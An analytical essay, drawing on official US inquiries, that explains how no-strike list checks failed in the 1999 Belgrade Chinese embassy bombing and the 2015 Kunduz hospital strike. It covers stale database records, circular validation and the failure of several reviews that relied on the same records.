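# Why no-strike checks failed in the Belgrade embassy and Kunduz hospital strikes, and what this means for automated checks

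## The two strikes and how a no-strike check works

A no-strike list is a register of places, such as hospitals, embassies, schools and religious sites, that armed forces may not attack unless the place has lost its legal protection. In a no-strike check, staff compare the coordinates of a proposed target with this list and related databases before a strike. The check failed in two American strikes, on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. The inquiries that followed publicly documented how the check works and where it can fail. Their findings matter again now that software can do much of the checking.

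On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US Air Force B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that supported the military. George Tenet, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said the headquarters was about 300 metres from the embassy (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999); other accounts say about 440 metres. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured at least 20 people, or 27 by the highest count. The Chinese government rejected the American explanation that the strike was a mistake.

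In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an AC-130U, a US Air Force gunship that fires on ground targets with heavy guns, attacked the trauma hospital that Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran in Kunduz. Afghan troops with American support were fighting the Taliban for the city. According to US Central Command, or CENTCOM (2016), the crew meant to hit an insurgent-controlled site about 400 metres away and mistook the hospital for it. The gunship fired 211 shells in 29 minutes. The US investigation counted 30 dead, while Doctors Without Borders (2016) gives 42 dead, 14 of them its own staff, and dozens wounded. The difference seems to come mostly from timing. The American commander in Afghanistan approved the investigation on 21 November 2015, and a week later Robert Burns (2015), in *NATO tries to reconcile death totals in Kunduz hospital strike*, reported that NATO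 was still trying to reconcile conflicting totals. MSF's later count is the better one, because MSF published it in December after searching the rubble, interviewing the families of missing people and checking with other hospitals.

Before the Belgrade strike, staff checked the databases, but Tenet testified that every database that included the embassy placed it at the site it had left in 1996, about four miles away. In Kunduz, the entry was right. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, confirmed that the hospital was on a no-strike list, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016), but nobody applied the list to the building under fire. Preventing the first error requires accurate databases, while preventing the second requires a reliable link between the list and the aircraft, and neither fix would have helped in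 the other case.

### How a site gets onto the list

The fullest public description of the check is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction from the Pentagon's senior military staff to the commands that plan and carry out strikes. It describes the parts of the check, but it is dated 11 December 2015, ten weeks after the Kunduz strike, so neither crew could have been following it. An earlier edition (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2009) already made regional commanders responsible for the no-strike list. A "no strike" system of some kind also existed in 1999. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999), John Hamre, then deputy secretary of defense, told Congress that the system's concept was sound but its databases were out of date.

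American intelligence keeps the identities, functions and coordinates of installations in a target database, which staff use to choose and verify targets. In 2015 this was the Modernized Integrated Database, which the Defense Intelligence Agency maintained. Each facility in it has a five-digit code for its function, such as 43410 for a hospital or 77810 for an embassy. To produce a first no-strike list for a country, staff query the database for every record with a protected code, and the command then adds or removes entries. If an analyst has coded a hospital as an office block, the hospital will be missing from the list even though it is in the database.

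Almost anyone who knows of a site can start an entry on the no-strike list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect nominations from intelligence agencies, the armed services, coalition partners and other government departments. They also tell commands to expect information by fax, telephone, email or personal visit, which is how a charity would likely submit it. A nomination should give the date, the country, the site's name, its coordinates and their accuracy, its perimeter and, if known, how many people work there and when. The command may list an at-risk site before anyone has verified it and confirm the details afterwards. This is sensible, because omitting a hospital could lead to a strike on it, which is worse than the delay a needless entry causes.

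Nominations then go for approval to the analytic office responsible for that kind of facility. The Defense Intelligence Agency looks for database errors, and the instruction lists four: inaccurate city-centre coordinates, several numbers or names for one place, numbers that do not match names, and wrong function codes. A clerk could find all four by comparing entries within the database. A stale record, which was once correct but is now out of date, has none of these errors. The embassy's old address was a real address with the right name and presumably the right code.

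The finished list has at least eight columns:

- country code
- identification number
- a suffix that separates facilities sharing a number
- record status
- function code
- name
- coordinates
- the method by which someone derived the coordinates

The last column records how precisely an analyst measured a position. No column in this minimum set records when anyone last confirmed that the occupant was still there. Commands should ask for an "expected duration of occupancy" when they collect a site's outline, and their coordinators should review the list often, but neither rule puts an expiry date on an entry. A stricter rule applies to satellite images used to support a damage estimate, which should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. According to a footnote, this limit does not imply a standard for how often the database is refreshed.

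Protected facilities fall into two categories by sensitivity. Category I has ten groups: diplomatic premises; religious, cultural and historical sites; the property of international and nongovernmental organisations; medical facilities, including military ones; schools and universities; refugee camps; prisons and prisoner-of-war camps; plants whose destruction could release toxic substances; dams and dikes; and facilities on which the safety of astronauts depends. Category II covers all other civilian facilities, including private housing, markets, power stations and grain stores. The Belgrade embassy and the Kunduz hospital both clearly fit Category I, the hospital both as a medical facility and as the property of a nongovernmental organisation, MSF, so a reviewer could not reasonably have left either out.

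The regional commander (for Afghanistan, the commander of CENTCOM) approves the list and should name a single No-Strike Coordinator to manage it. After approval, the commander must send the list to all subordinate and supporting commands, which must pass it down to every level. Units normally get the list through the database itself, and those without a connection get it by web posting, email or military message. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that any delay in sending out changes raises the risk of unintended damage. A unit in the field can therefore be working from an old copy, or none, even when headquarters has a correct list.

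The no-strike list is easy to confuse with the restricted target list, which holds valid military targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions. A commander might, for example, forbid destroying a radio station because intelligence officers want to keep listening to it. The two lists must stay separate because forces may not attack a no-strike site at all unless its status changes. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's general manual on targeting, added a discussion of how target lists relate to the no-strike list, which suggests that commands had found the boundary unclear.

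A place can also be on the no-strike list without being protected by international law. The American definition covers objects protected by either international law or the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire), which can be stricter than the law. Germany made this point in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), noting that a place may be listed for policy reasons alone, so not every attack on a listed place violates the law.

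Sites can lose their protection, for example if fighters store weapons in a school. The Geneva Conventions give hospitals an extra safeguard, which is that they lose protection only after ignoring a warning that sets a reasonable time limit where appropriate. Normally the regional commander or a designated deputy must take a site off the no-strike list before anyone attacks it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow two exceptions, one for urgent strikes where intelligence confirms military use and the other for troops taking fire from the site. The Intercept reported that the military's own inquiry found no gunfire had come from the Kunduz hospital, so the second exception would not have covered it.

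### Comparing a target with the list

Hamre divided American targeting into four stages: guidance from the president, development of targets, approval, and execution. During development, staff turn a general proposal, such as hitting the agency that supplies the Yugoslav army, into a target folder, the file that reviewers and commanders read before they approve a strike. Somebody also has to turn a name or street address into coordinates, a step called geolocation. The Belgrade strike first went wrong at this step.

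The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe two ways of checking a target against the no-strike list. In the first, commands compare entries to make sure that nothing on the no-strike list is also on a target list, and they repeat the comparison whenever either list changes. The second is a search by position. Comparing entries would not have caught the error in Belgrade, because the target folder named a supply agency, which was a legitimate target with its own identity. Only a search by position can show that the coordinates given for one institution fall on another's building.

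Reduced to its logic, the search has four steps.

1. Take the coordinates of the aim point, the exact place at which the weapon is to strike. For a large facility, take its outline.
2. Search the list for entries at that place and within a set radius of it.
3. Return each match with its name, function and distance, or return nothing.
4. Act on the answer. If the target itself is a listed site, stop, unless a commander with the authority has changed its status or an exception applies. If a listed site lies nearby, estimate the harm to it. If the search returns nothing, the list gives no reason to stop.

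The harm estimate in the fourth step is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of what a strike would do to people and buildings near the target. It also supplies the radius. Engineers calculate a "collateral effects radius" for each weapon, the distance within which the risk to bystanders exceeds a set threshold. In the first three of the method's five levels, that threshold is a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds to a person standing unprotected on open ground in a summer-weight uniform. Level 1 uses one large radius meant to cover nearly every non-nuclear American weapon. If no protected object lies inside it, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. If one does, the analyst moves up a level and tries a particular weapon, a delayed fuse or some other restriction that shrinks the danger area. Level 5 estimates the number of civilian casualties. If that number exceeds the operation's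 limit, the decision normally goes to the secretary of defense or the president.

In a hypothetical case, a command plans to bomb an arms depot and searches the no-strike list for entries within 200 metres of the aim point. A clinic stands 140 metres to the east, having moved there last spring from a building 2,600 metres west of the depot. Whether the search finds the clinic depends on the location field in its record.

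If the record is correct, the search finds the clinic at 140 metres, and staff can shift the aim point, choose a smaller bomb, or cancel the strike. If the clinic's entry still points to its old building, the nearest listed site is 2,600 metres away, so the search returns nothing and the strike goes ahead with a working clinic inside the danger area.

Now suppose an analyst has also confused the two buildings, so the aim point lies on the clinic itself. With the correct record, the search finds a clinic 0 metres away. This is the strongest warning the check can give, and it exposes a geolocation error that nobody was looking for. With the stale record, the nearest entry is 2,740 metres away (2,600 plus 140), and the search again returns nothing. Tenet argued that an accurate entry would have exposed the error in Belgrade, because staff would have noticed that the supposed supply headquarters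 was the Chinese embassy.

Let *d* be the distance from the aim point to the site's *recorded* position, *D* the distance to its *real* position, and *r* the search radius. The check gives an alarm when *d* ≤ *r*, but the site is in danger when *D* ≤ *r*, so the check misses a site in danger whenever *D* ≤ *r* < *d*. A wider radius would not be a good solution. The command would have to search almost three kilometres in every direction to catch the clinic in the last case, and would have had to search more than six to catch the embassy. In a capital city, a circle of that size takes in so many schools, churches and clinics that nearly every target would set off the alarm, and staff would soon find it useless.

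An empty result can thus mean either that no protected site is near or that the list has no correct record of one, and the search doesn't show which. The Joint Chiefs of Staff partly address this at Level 1, where analysts should also check any available imagery for protected sites missing from the list. This helps when a building's appearance shows what it is used for. But by Tenet's account, the satellite pictures of the Belgrade target showed no flags, seals or clear markings that would identify an embassy.

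Nor does the method's own allowance for error cover a mistake of this kind. The radius includes a margin called total error, which combines the scatter of the weapon with the uncertainty in the target's measured position:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

Each figure is the radius that contains 90 per cent of cases. If bombs land within 12 metres of the aim point nine times in ten, and the measured position is good to 5 metres nine times in ten, the total error is 13 metres. This total allows for imprecise measurement of the right building, but not for precise measurement of the wrong building hundreds of metres away. The instruction leaves positive identification of the target mainly to people other than the damage analyst, although the analyst should confirm that they have done it. A footnote states that most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets,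 so the most elaborate part of the procedure deals with a less common cause.

For a gunship, even the estimate may be absent. The 2015 instruction requires none for guns of up to 105 millimetres that fire directly from the air at the ground, on the reasoning that the danger comes from where the rounds land and not from the blast of each shell. Its examples include the 40-millimetre Bofors and a 105-millimetre gun, both carried by the AC-130U. When time is short, the instruction also permits a rougher "field" estimate, often spoken, by the aircrew or by the person on the ground who directs the aircraft's fire, the joint terminal attack controller (JTAC). The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that brings more risk. The duty to check each target against the no-strike list has no such exemption. In a gunship attack on a city, the list check may therefore be the only formal check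 on position left, and the crew must make it when they have the least time.

### The five conditions

The check protects a site only if five conditions all hold, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. If any of the first four fails, the people involved usually notice nothing wrong.

1. **The site is on the list.** Someone must have reported it, and an analyst must have given it a protected function code. Kunduz met this condition in full. In Belgrade the databases did contain the embassy, so the trouble was not a missing entry.

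2. **The recorded position is current.** Here Belgrade failed. The embassy had moved in 1996 and its entry had not.

3. **The coordinates that staff check are those of the real aim point.** Belgrade, oddly enough, met this condition. Staff searched around the very spot that the bombs later hit; they were mistaken about what stood there, which is the kind of mistake a good list exists to catch. In Kunduz the intended site and the building under fire were about 400 metres apart, so even a careful check of the first would have given no clearance for the second.

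4. **Someone makes the comparison.** A list protects nothing while it sits in a database that the crew cannot reach or does not consult. The Kunduz gunship had lost its data link, and the crew did not check the building against the list. Aircraft systems in Afghanistan now have the list loaded before take-off, CENTCOM reported in 2016, so that crews depend less on communications after launch.

5. **The alarm reaches someone who can stop the strike in time.** How much time there is depends on the weapon. A bomber crew can turn back until it releases its bombs, and after that a warning is useless. A gunship fires round after round, and at Kunduz a message to the right person could still have saved lives at any point in those 29 minutes.

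## Belgrade: how the wrong building was located and passed every review

In March 1999 the American command was looking for more targets in Yugoslavia, and CIA officers proposed the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement (FDSP). The CIA normally advised on which kinds of target mattered and left the coordinates of particular buildings to others. This time its officers put together the entire target folder themselves, with no written procedures to follow and little involvement from senior managers. Tenet testified that the FDSP headquarters was the only target the CIA nominated in the campaign.

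The nomination came from the CIA's Counter-Proliferation Division, a small office that tracked the spread of missiles and of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, a summary by the media-watch group FAIR of the newspaper's April 2000 inquiry. The office had no experience of targeting or of the Balkans, though others at the agency knew the region well. The CIA's Balkan Task Force wrote in *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999) that its analysts had followed the discussion of the target on Lotus Notes, an office messaging program, but had not joined in because they had no special knowledge that would have let them correct the mistake. That may well be true of those analysts, but Tenet said that some CIA employees did know where the embassy was, and nobody consulted them.

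### From an address to a building

The officers had the right address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, so the error came after they obtained it. How they got it is less clear. An official said at the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999), three days after the strike, that multiple sources had supplied it. A senior State Department official later said that an analyst had found it on the internet, according to Time's *Now China Will Be Even Madder Over Bombing*.

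In mid-April an intelligence officer in Washington looked for the building on two commercial maps of the city, from 1989 and 1996, and on a 1997 map from the US government's National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA). None of them showed the FDSP. The 1997 map had no street numbers, and it showed an unlabeled building at the spot the bombs later hit.

The officer fell back on intersection and resection, two techniques that the US Army teaches its soldiers. The Army's manual of the time, *Map Reading and Land Navigation* (1993), describes both.

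Soldiers use intersection to locate an object they cannot reach. A soldier stands at a known point, takes a compass bearing on the object and draws a line on the map from that point along the bearing, then does the same from another known point. The object is where the lines cross. For example, if a soldier sees a water tower exactly to the north-east, walks 1,000 metres due east and then sees it exactly to the north-west, the tower is 500 metres east and 500 metres north of the starting point.

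In resection, the soldier uses landmarks whose locations he knows to find his own position. If a church is due north of him and a factory chimney due east, he draws a line south from the church and a line west from the chimney, and he is standing where they meet. If he is on a road that appears on the map, he needs only one landmark, because the road is the other line. The manual calls this variant modified resection.

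Both techniques are approximate. A bearing that is wrong by one degree moves the line about 12 metres at the distance of the water tower, and about 28 metres at a mile. Army Study Guide, an unofficial training site, gives the standard for a soldier finding his own position with map and compass as within 100 metres of the true one. That is accurate enough for a patrol, which can look around when it arrives, but in a city a circle of that radius can include several buildings. The manual recommends a third bearing where possible, which gives the soldier some protection because if the three lines don't meet at a point, at least one of them is wrong.

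Nobody in Washington could take a compass bearing on the FDSP. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999) gives the fullest account of what the officer did instead. Thomas Pickering, the under secretary of state who took the American findings to Beijing in June 1999, said the officer marked three buildings with known addresses on the 1997 map: the Hyatt Hotel, the Intercontinental Hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party. All three stood about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer then drew parallel lines from them to the boulevard and assumed that buildings there had the same house numbers as the buildings level with them to the east.

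This resembles modified resection, with the boulevard as the road, but it uses house numbers instead of compass bearings. The city council chose those numbers and may have followed a different rule on the next street, so they don't measure position as bearings do. Pickering said the method assumes that parallel streets share a numbering system, that odd and even numbers fall on the same sides, and that the sequence stays in step even where a street changes its name. He said a number of these assumptions were wrong but did not specify which.

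An example with two imaginary streets shows how large an error this can produce. The streets are a mile apart and both run north from a river. On the eastern street, number 10 is 200 metres from the river and number 20 is 400 metres from it, so number 2 should be at 40 metres. An analyst looking for number 2 on the western street draws a line due west from that point. If the western numbers also begin at the river, the line reaches the right building. If they begin 300 metres further north, beyond a park, number 2 is at 340 metres and the analyst has picked a building 300 metres south of it.

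More careful drawing would not help, and neither would a third landmark, although in a real resection a third landmark can reveal an error. Number 30 on the eastern street, for example, would fit the pattern because it is on the street whose numbering nobody doubts. The analyst would grow more confident without having tested whether the target's street was numbered the same way.

In Belgrade the lines led to the Chinese embassy, whose address was on a small side street, not on Bulevar Umetnosti. Pickering and Tenet both put the real FDSP about 300 metres away. Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000) gives a matching figure of 330 yards, and in it the military analyst William Arkin says the officer picked a building four buildings off. Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade* gives a longer distance of 440 metres. The accounts don't state which points they measure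 between, which might explain part of the gap.

One of the officials conceded at the Department of Defense briefing that such an extrapolation "is less than precise" and said this was why the system had multiple checks.

### What the reviewers asked

CIA staff met three times to review the nomination. Nobody at these meetings explained or asked how the officer had found the building. From then on the location "took on the mantle of fact", as both Tenet and Pickering put it. The folder went up to the agency's associate deputy director for military support. Tenet told Congress that he would have approved it himself, because he would have assumed that people at the working level had dealt with such questions. His answer suggests that approval by another senior official would have added very little.

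The finished folder gave coordinates without any warning that they were a rough estimate, and the paperwork may have made matters worse. According to FAIR, the analyst downloaded a targeting form from a secure Pentagon computer, filled it in and sent it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so the proposal looked more advanced than it was. A reader who sees full coordinates on an official form cannot tell that they are rough.

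In late April the CIA sent the folder to the Pentagon and simultaneously sent a copy, for information, to its representative at European Command, the American military headquarters for the region. European Command's staff reviewed the target and submitted it to Washington for approval. The proposal had begun in Washington, but it came back looking like a complete package from the field, and Pentagon officials accepted it as one. Tenet said that nobody had meant to bypass the rules, but allowed that sending the folder both ways may have added to the confusion.

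The official accounts do not quite agree on what the Pentagon did. Testifying beside Tenet, Hamre said that the review that should have taken place in Washington "did not occur". A month earlier, Pickering had told the Chinese government that the Pentagon did review the target and found nothing different from the review in Europe. Hamre said he knew of no difference between the two accounts, and they can be read as consistent. According to Hamre's written testimony, several national intelligence agencies should evaluate any target developed in Washington before anyone submits it for approval. Pickering said that nobody outside the Defense Department examined the package after European Command had submitted it. Probably the other agencies never evaluated the target, and the Pentagon gave a quicker look to a folder that seemed finished. This fits FAIR's summary, in which the Joint Chiefs never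 reviewed the target thoroughly, for reasons the newspaper could not establish.

Hamre placed the failure in target development and target approval, the middle two of his four stages. He found no fault with the president's guidance, which gave nobody authority to attack an embassy, or with the execution, because the bomber crew hit the target they were ordered to hit. During approval, senior officers asked whether the target was legitimate, how its loss would affect the Yugoslav war effort and how to limit harm to its surroundings. They did not ask how anyone knew the FDSP was at those coordinates. Hamre said this was normal, because approvers assumed the developers had located a target properly.

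For many targets the assumption does little harm. A refinery or a railway yard is easy to recognise from above, so anyone who looks at a photograph can see whether the coordinates are right, but a photograph doesn't show which organisation occupies an office block. Hamre argued that senior officers would have questioned the location if the folder had named the method. Some probably would have, since the Army taught the method and its limits were known, but they could also have asked which method was used. Tenet's explanation was that "everybody assumed someone else would validate it".

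Reviewers studied satellite pictures, which showed a building of five or six storeys next to a lower one that looked something like a warehouse, with a fence around the site. An official at the May briefing said that this fitted the general description of a headquarters. A senior intelligence official quoted by FAIR disagreed, saying any imagery expert should have seen that it looked nothing like a warehouse or a Serbian government building. Accounts also differed on what the building was supposed to be. The folder that circulated among commanders was labelled "Belgrade Warehouse 1", according to Wikipedia, and General Jean-Pierre Kelche, France's chief of defence staff, understood the target to be an arms store. But Tenet told Congress it was a headquarters. If people expecting an office and people expecting a warehouse could both accept the same picture, it was weak evidence for either.

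Haste explains only a little of this. Hamre agreed that the command was pressing for more targets, and an official at the May briefing spoke of a compromise between speed and checking "one more map". But about three weeks passed between the work on the maps and the strike. In that time, the only person to question the location was a CIA officer who had no part in the targeting. The officer telephoned military staff in Naples but failed to stop the attack.

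### Why several checks counted as one

Staff at European Command checked the coordinates on the target data sheet against those in the database, and the two matched. But a NIMA analyst had entered the database coordinates for this target, and they were based on the same identification of the building. Tenet called the process circular. This is circular validation, which means checking a fact against a record made from that fact.

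Such a comparison can catch a mistyped digit but not a wrong building, because the sheet and the database would have agreed whether the officer had picked the embassy, a school or the real FDSP on the map.

This also explains how two answers in the May briefing can both be true. A reporter asked whether anybody went back to confirm that the coordinates belonged to the address, and the reply was that in retrospect there should be a process for that. A later answer was that staff check both the coordinates and the no-strike list. Staff did check the coordinates, but only against a copy of the same coordinates, never against the address.

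The search for protected sites had a related weakness. Pickering said that the target databases and the "no-hit" list "were not independently constructed", so they all listed the embassy's old address, and checking another database did not expose the error.

Some arithmetic shows what a reviewer adds in these conditions. The numbers are invented. Suppose each reviewer has a one-in-five chance of missing a wrong location. If four reviewers work from separate sources, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or one in 625. Now suppose that all four rely on a single record, and that in one case out of ten this record contains the same error as the folder. Whenever it does, every reviewer misses the error. Otherwise they perform as before. With *q* for the chance that the shared record is wrong, *m* for the chance that one reviewer misses the error and *n* for the number of reviewers:

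chance that everyone misses it = *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*ⁿ

One reviewer misses the error 28 per cent of the time, and four miss it 10.1 per cent of the time. Ten still miss it 10 per cent of the time, because adding reviewers cannot bring the rate below *q*. In Belgrade the shared records were wrong, so *q* was in effect 1, and the reviews in Virginia, Europe and the Pentagon gave no more protection than a single check, which had already failed.

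A less reliable reviewer with a separate source would have been more useful than one who relied on the same database. American diplomats had visited the embassy at its new site, and Pickering said that its address was in the phone book. Someone who had served in Belgrade might have misremembered the street, but would not have repeated the database's error.

### The athletic facility next door

One review, the collateral damage estimate, did change the plan. Planners working on it noticed an athletic facility near the aim point, and Hamre told Congress that this was one of the reasons for attacking at midnight, when nobody would be using the facility. According to Pickering, the bombs hit no other building in the immediate vicinity.

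They were wrong only about the building in the middle, whose identity they took from the folder. That mistake also led them to attack at midnight, when a government office is likely to be almost empty but a diplomatic compound where people live is not. BBC's *The night the US bombed a Chinese embassy* recounts that one of the five bombs went through the roof of the ambassador's residence, beside the main building, and did not explode, which probably saved his life.

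The procedure did affect targeting decisions. At the May briefing, an official said that staff regularly dropped targets because of cross-checks and at other times had moved aim points to spare something nearby.

### One target in 900

Hamre put the strike in the context of the whole campaign. Allied aircraft flew more than 9,300 strike sorties, dropped over 24,000 bombs and missiles, and attacked over 900 targets. They caused unintended damage in 30 cases, which he divided in July 1999 as follows.

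| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Aircraft hit the right target, but civilians died | 10 |
| Human error led to the wrong target | 3 |
| Equipment failed | 2 |
| Not yet determined, either human error or equipment | 14 |
| Planners placed a legitimate target in the wrong building (the embassy) | 1 |

Hamre knew of no other case like the embassy, and he concluded that the system for locating targets had worked for 99.9 per cent of them. His arithmetic is correct, since one in 900 is about 0.11 per cent. The figures are decent evidence that planners did not routinely bomb the wrong address, but they support a weaker conclusion than the one Hamre drew.

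His count includes only mistakes that somebody noticed. If the officer's lines had ended at some other Yugoslav government office, the bombs would have destroyed it and the planners might well have recorded a success. The Chinese embassy was probably the most noticeable building in the city to hit by mistake. Fourteen cases were also still open when Hamre testified. Even if he had missed none, one case in 900 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 160.

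Dividing by the total of 900 also understates the failure rate for office buildings in large cities, because the total includes bridges and other structures that are hard to mistake for anything else. Hamre said that such office buildings were far harder to locate, but he did not say how many of the 900 were of that sort. If there were 50, their known failure rate was 2 per cent. Pickering said that the officers inferred a position from the house numbers on parallel streets only this once, so the method failed the only time they used it.

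Hamre's totals also do not measure how good the reviews were, because a low number of misplaced targets could mean either that reviewers caught many errors or that the people who located the targets made few. One badly misplaced target did reach the reviewers, and all of them passed it. Pickering said this was partly because the long run of correct locations had given everyone involved high confidence in the procedures, so nobody up the chain of command questioned this location.

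## Belgrade: why no database held the embassy's new address

China moved its Belgrade embassy in 1996 from the old city to a new building across the river, and the move was no secret. American diplomats attended functions there until the United States closed its own embassy and evacuated the staff on 24 March 1999. Salon's *Why the Chinese embassy was bombed* (1999) reported that the visitors included the US ambassador and the chief of the CIA's mission in the city. Pickering said the new address was in the phone book and on the diplomatic list, the directory of foreign missions in a capital.

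The 1989 street map predated the embassy's move, the 1996 one did not show the embassy, and the American map of 1997 still had it in the old city. Investigators later found maps with the right location, but also maps without it that the Yugoslav government had produced after 1996. Tenet told Congress that critics made too much of the 1997 map, because any city map is out of date the day after publication and the databases are what matter. But the CIA (1999) told its staff a week after the strike that the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency, NIMA and European Command also lacked the correct location. According to the New Zealand news site Scoop, however, a NATO flight controller told The Observer that the alliance's no-strike map had the embassy at its correct address.

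### A fact that nobody filed

At the Department of Defense briefing three days after the strike, an official said that a database falls out of date when nobody reports a change or when somebody reports it but nobody enters it. Staff had searched stored messages and found none about the embassy's move. By mid-June investigators had found one report, from 1997, that gave the correct address. Tenet said that the address was incidental to the report's subject and that nobody had entered it in the database. Most of the people who knew the address apparently never reported it, so both failures happened in Belgrade.

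A reporter asked who was responsible for reporting such a move. "Anybody," the official replied, and he mentioned diplomats, civilian intelligence officers and the military. When no particular person is required to report a fact, each person who knows it can reasonably assume that someone else has. Another reporter suggested that people had thought the embassy's location too obvious to mention, and the official said he did not know. The suggestion is plausible, because a diplomat writing up a reception there would record what the hosts said and leave out the address.

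A missing record, an outdated record and one that was never copied between databases behave differently in a search, so "old data" is too broad a term for all three.

| Fault | Search around the site's real position | Search for the site by name | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing: nobody ever listed the site | Nothing | Nothing | Discover the site |
| Stale: the entry was right until the site moved | Nothing | A precise but wrong position | Confirm old entries again |
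| Uncopied: the right position is in one system but not in the one used for checks | Nothing | Right or wrong, depending on the system | Copy the entry across |

The search by position finds nothing in all three cases, but a stale record is the hardest to discover. An auditor comparing the no-strike list with the diplomatic list would notice if China's embassy were missing, but would probably tick it off if it were listed with a name and coordinates.

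The targeting databases still listed the embassy's old address because nobody had copied the new one from the 1997 report. The old address had spread much more easily because the databases were not independent of each other. The new address might have spread the same way if anyone had entered it in one of them.

A stale record also leads planners to keep sparing the old building when it no longer needs protection. The outdated entry still misled people after the strike. One official recalled that when he heard that the embassy had been hit, he looked through that night's targets and assumed that the nearest one was the Defence Ministry, in the old city.

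### Why nobody kept the entry current

Tenet attributed the neglect to the purpose of the databases, which was to catalogue "targets, not non-targets". Analysts updated records of military installations first, because those threaten American forces. Foreign embassies got little attention because nobody meant to attack them. He said America's own embassies were an exception, because the government needs their records to plan evacuations.

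That exception suggests that entries stayed current when somebody used them. An officer planning an evacuation will soon find out that an embassy's entry is wrong. Hardly anyone needed the entry for the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, so nobody found the mistake, and it may well have mattered for the first time during the check in the spring of 1999.

Maintaining the databases also did little for anyone's career. Tenet described database production as "low visibility, unrewarding, and unappreciated", and said it was often the first activity agencies cut when resources were tight. Managers focused on it occasionally, mostly after something had gone wrong.

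Officials differed on how far a lack of money was to blame. At the May briefing, one said that money for more staff would have made the databases more current, and that the same people had often worked on targets in Iraq and then in Yugoslavia. Tenet put less weight on the size of the budget and said that the agencies had for too long taken people off maintenance to support current operations. If he was right, extra money alone might have changed little, because managers could have spent it on the next crisis too.

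Tenet had seen the problem coming. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reported that he issued a secret strategy paper in March 1999, the month his officers began to consider the FDSP as a target. The paper called for accurate and current databases, "not just post-warning surge", meaning a rush to update them once a crisis has begun. The bombing came two months later, probably too soon for the paper to have changed much. In its annual report for 1999, the U.S. Intelligence Community called the bombing "a painful wake-up call" and, in the same passage, warned about the neglect of routine work.

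The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Intelligence System May Face Review* (1999) reports that the American military had already relied on an automated inventory of sensitive sites in its 1995 campaign against Bosnian Serb forces, and that experts said it kept planners from unwittingly choosing such a site. Such a program can compare a target with thousands of entries, but someone still has to supply the new address when an embassy moves. Tenet suggested to the committee that some data should be added automatically. This might have captured the address in the 1997 report, but it would not have helped with the visitors who never wrote the address down.

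### The people who knew the city

The outdated entry would have mattered much less if the planners had shown the target to someone who had recently lived in Belgrade. A senior intelligence official told Salon that nobody on the CIA's targeting team had been there very recently. The agency did not assign its last chief of operations in the city, or any of the officers who had run spies there, to review the targets. They could presumably have been reached, because the American embassy had closed only about three weeks before the officer in Washington began work on the maps.

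Frank Anderson, a retired senior CIA official, was not surprised by this. He told Salon that a targeting team would think it did not need such people in the room and would assume its database already held the basic intelligence. So planners could treat the database as a reason not to ask anyone. Another retired intelligence officer was astonished, and said that in his day the agency required its people to go out and photograph the Chinese embassy.

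A CIA memo lists advice on "targets to avoid" among the duties of the agency's Balkan Task Force, but the task force's analysts believed they had nothing to add. According to the Associated Press's *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*, an operative later argued in a lawsuit that his boss could have prevented the strike by checking with sources who knew the city at first hand. The operative had an interest in saying so, because he was contesting the agency's decision to blame him. But Tenet had already conceded that the reviewers should have consulted people who knew where the embassy was.

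### How an empty search became a clearance

Defense Secretary William Cohen said at a news conference, reported by the military news service DVIDS, that every embassy in Belgrade was on the no-strike list. Staff checked the target's coordinates against this list and other databases. The official at the May briefing said the checks found other facilities that planners did not want to hit, and that planners had judged all of these safe from the strike. These results may have made the search more convincing, since a search that finds several protected sites seems likely to have found them all.

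The reviewers then reasoned roughly as follows:

1. If a protected site stood at or beside the aim point, the databases would have an entry for it there.
2. They have no such entry.
3. So no protected site stands there.

The argument is valid and its second premise was true, but its first premise was false. Nobody had to defend that premise because it could be left unstated. Tenet called it a "mistaken assumption" that the information in the databases would necessarily be accurate.

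Once the staff had concluded that the embassy was not nearby, they had no reason to make the inquiries that would have proved them wrong. A reporter asked whether the Western missions in Belgrade would have known how to reach the Chinese. The official said staff could have tried that if they had suspected that the embassy was nearby. Pickering also told the Chinese government that the planners made no effort to verify the embassy's location because they knew of no diplomatic site close to the target. The database was supposed to alert staff to a nearby embassy, but its entry was wrong, so they received no warning and did not check further.

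Following up would have taken little effort. After the strike, American officials asked foreign embassies for the addresses of their missions in Belgrade, and the embassies were happy to give them, Time's Douglas Waller reported. Some governments had already phoned NATO with theirs. Before a strike, a call about a single embassy could reveal where the bombs were going to fall, but asking every embassy in a capital already under attack would reveal very little.

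Satellite pictures showed what was on the ground but no flag or seal to identify who occupied the building, so they did not correct the outdated record. A reporter at the briefing objected that it was a big building with Chinese flags outside and that everyone in Belgrade seemed to know it. Both accounts could be right, since a flag that is easy to see from the street may be invisible from above.

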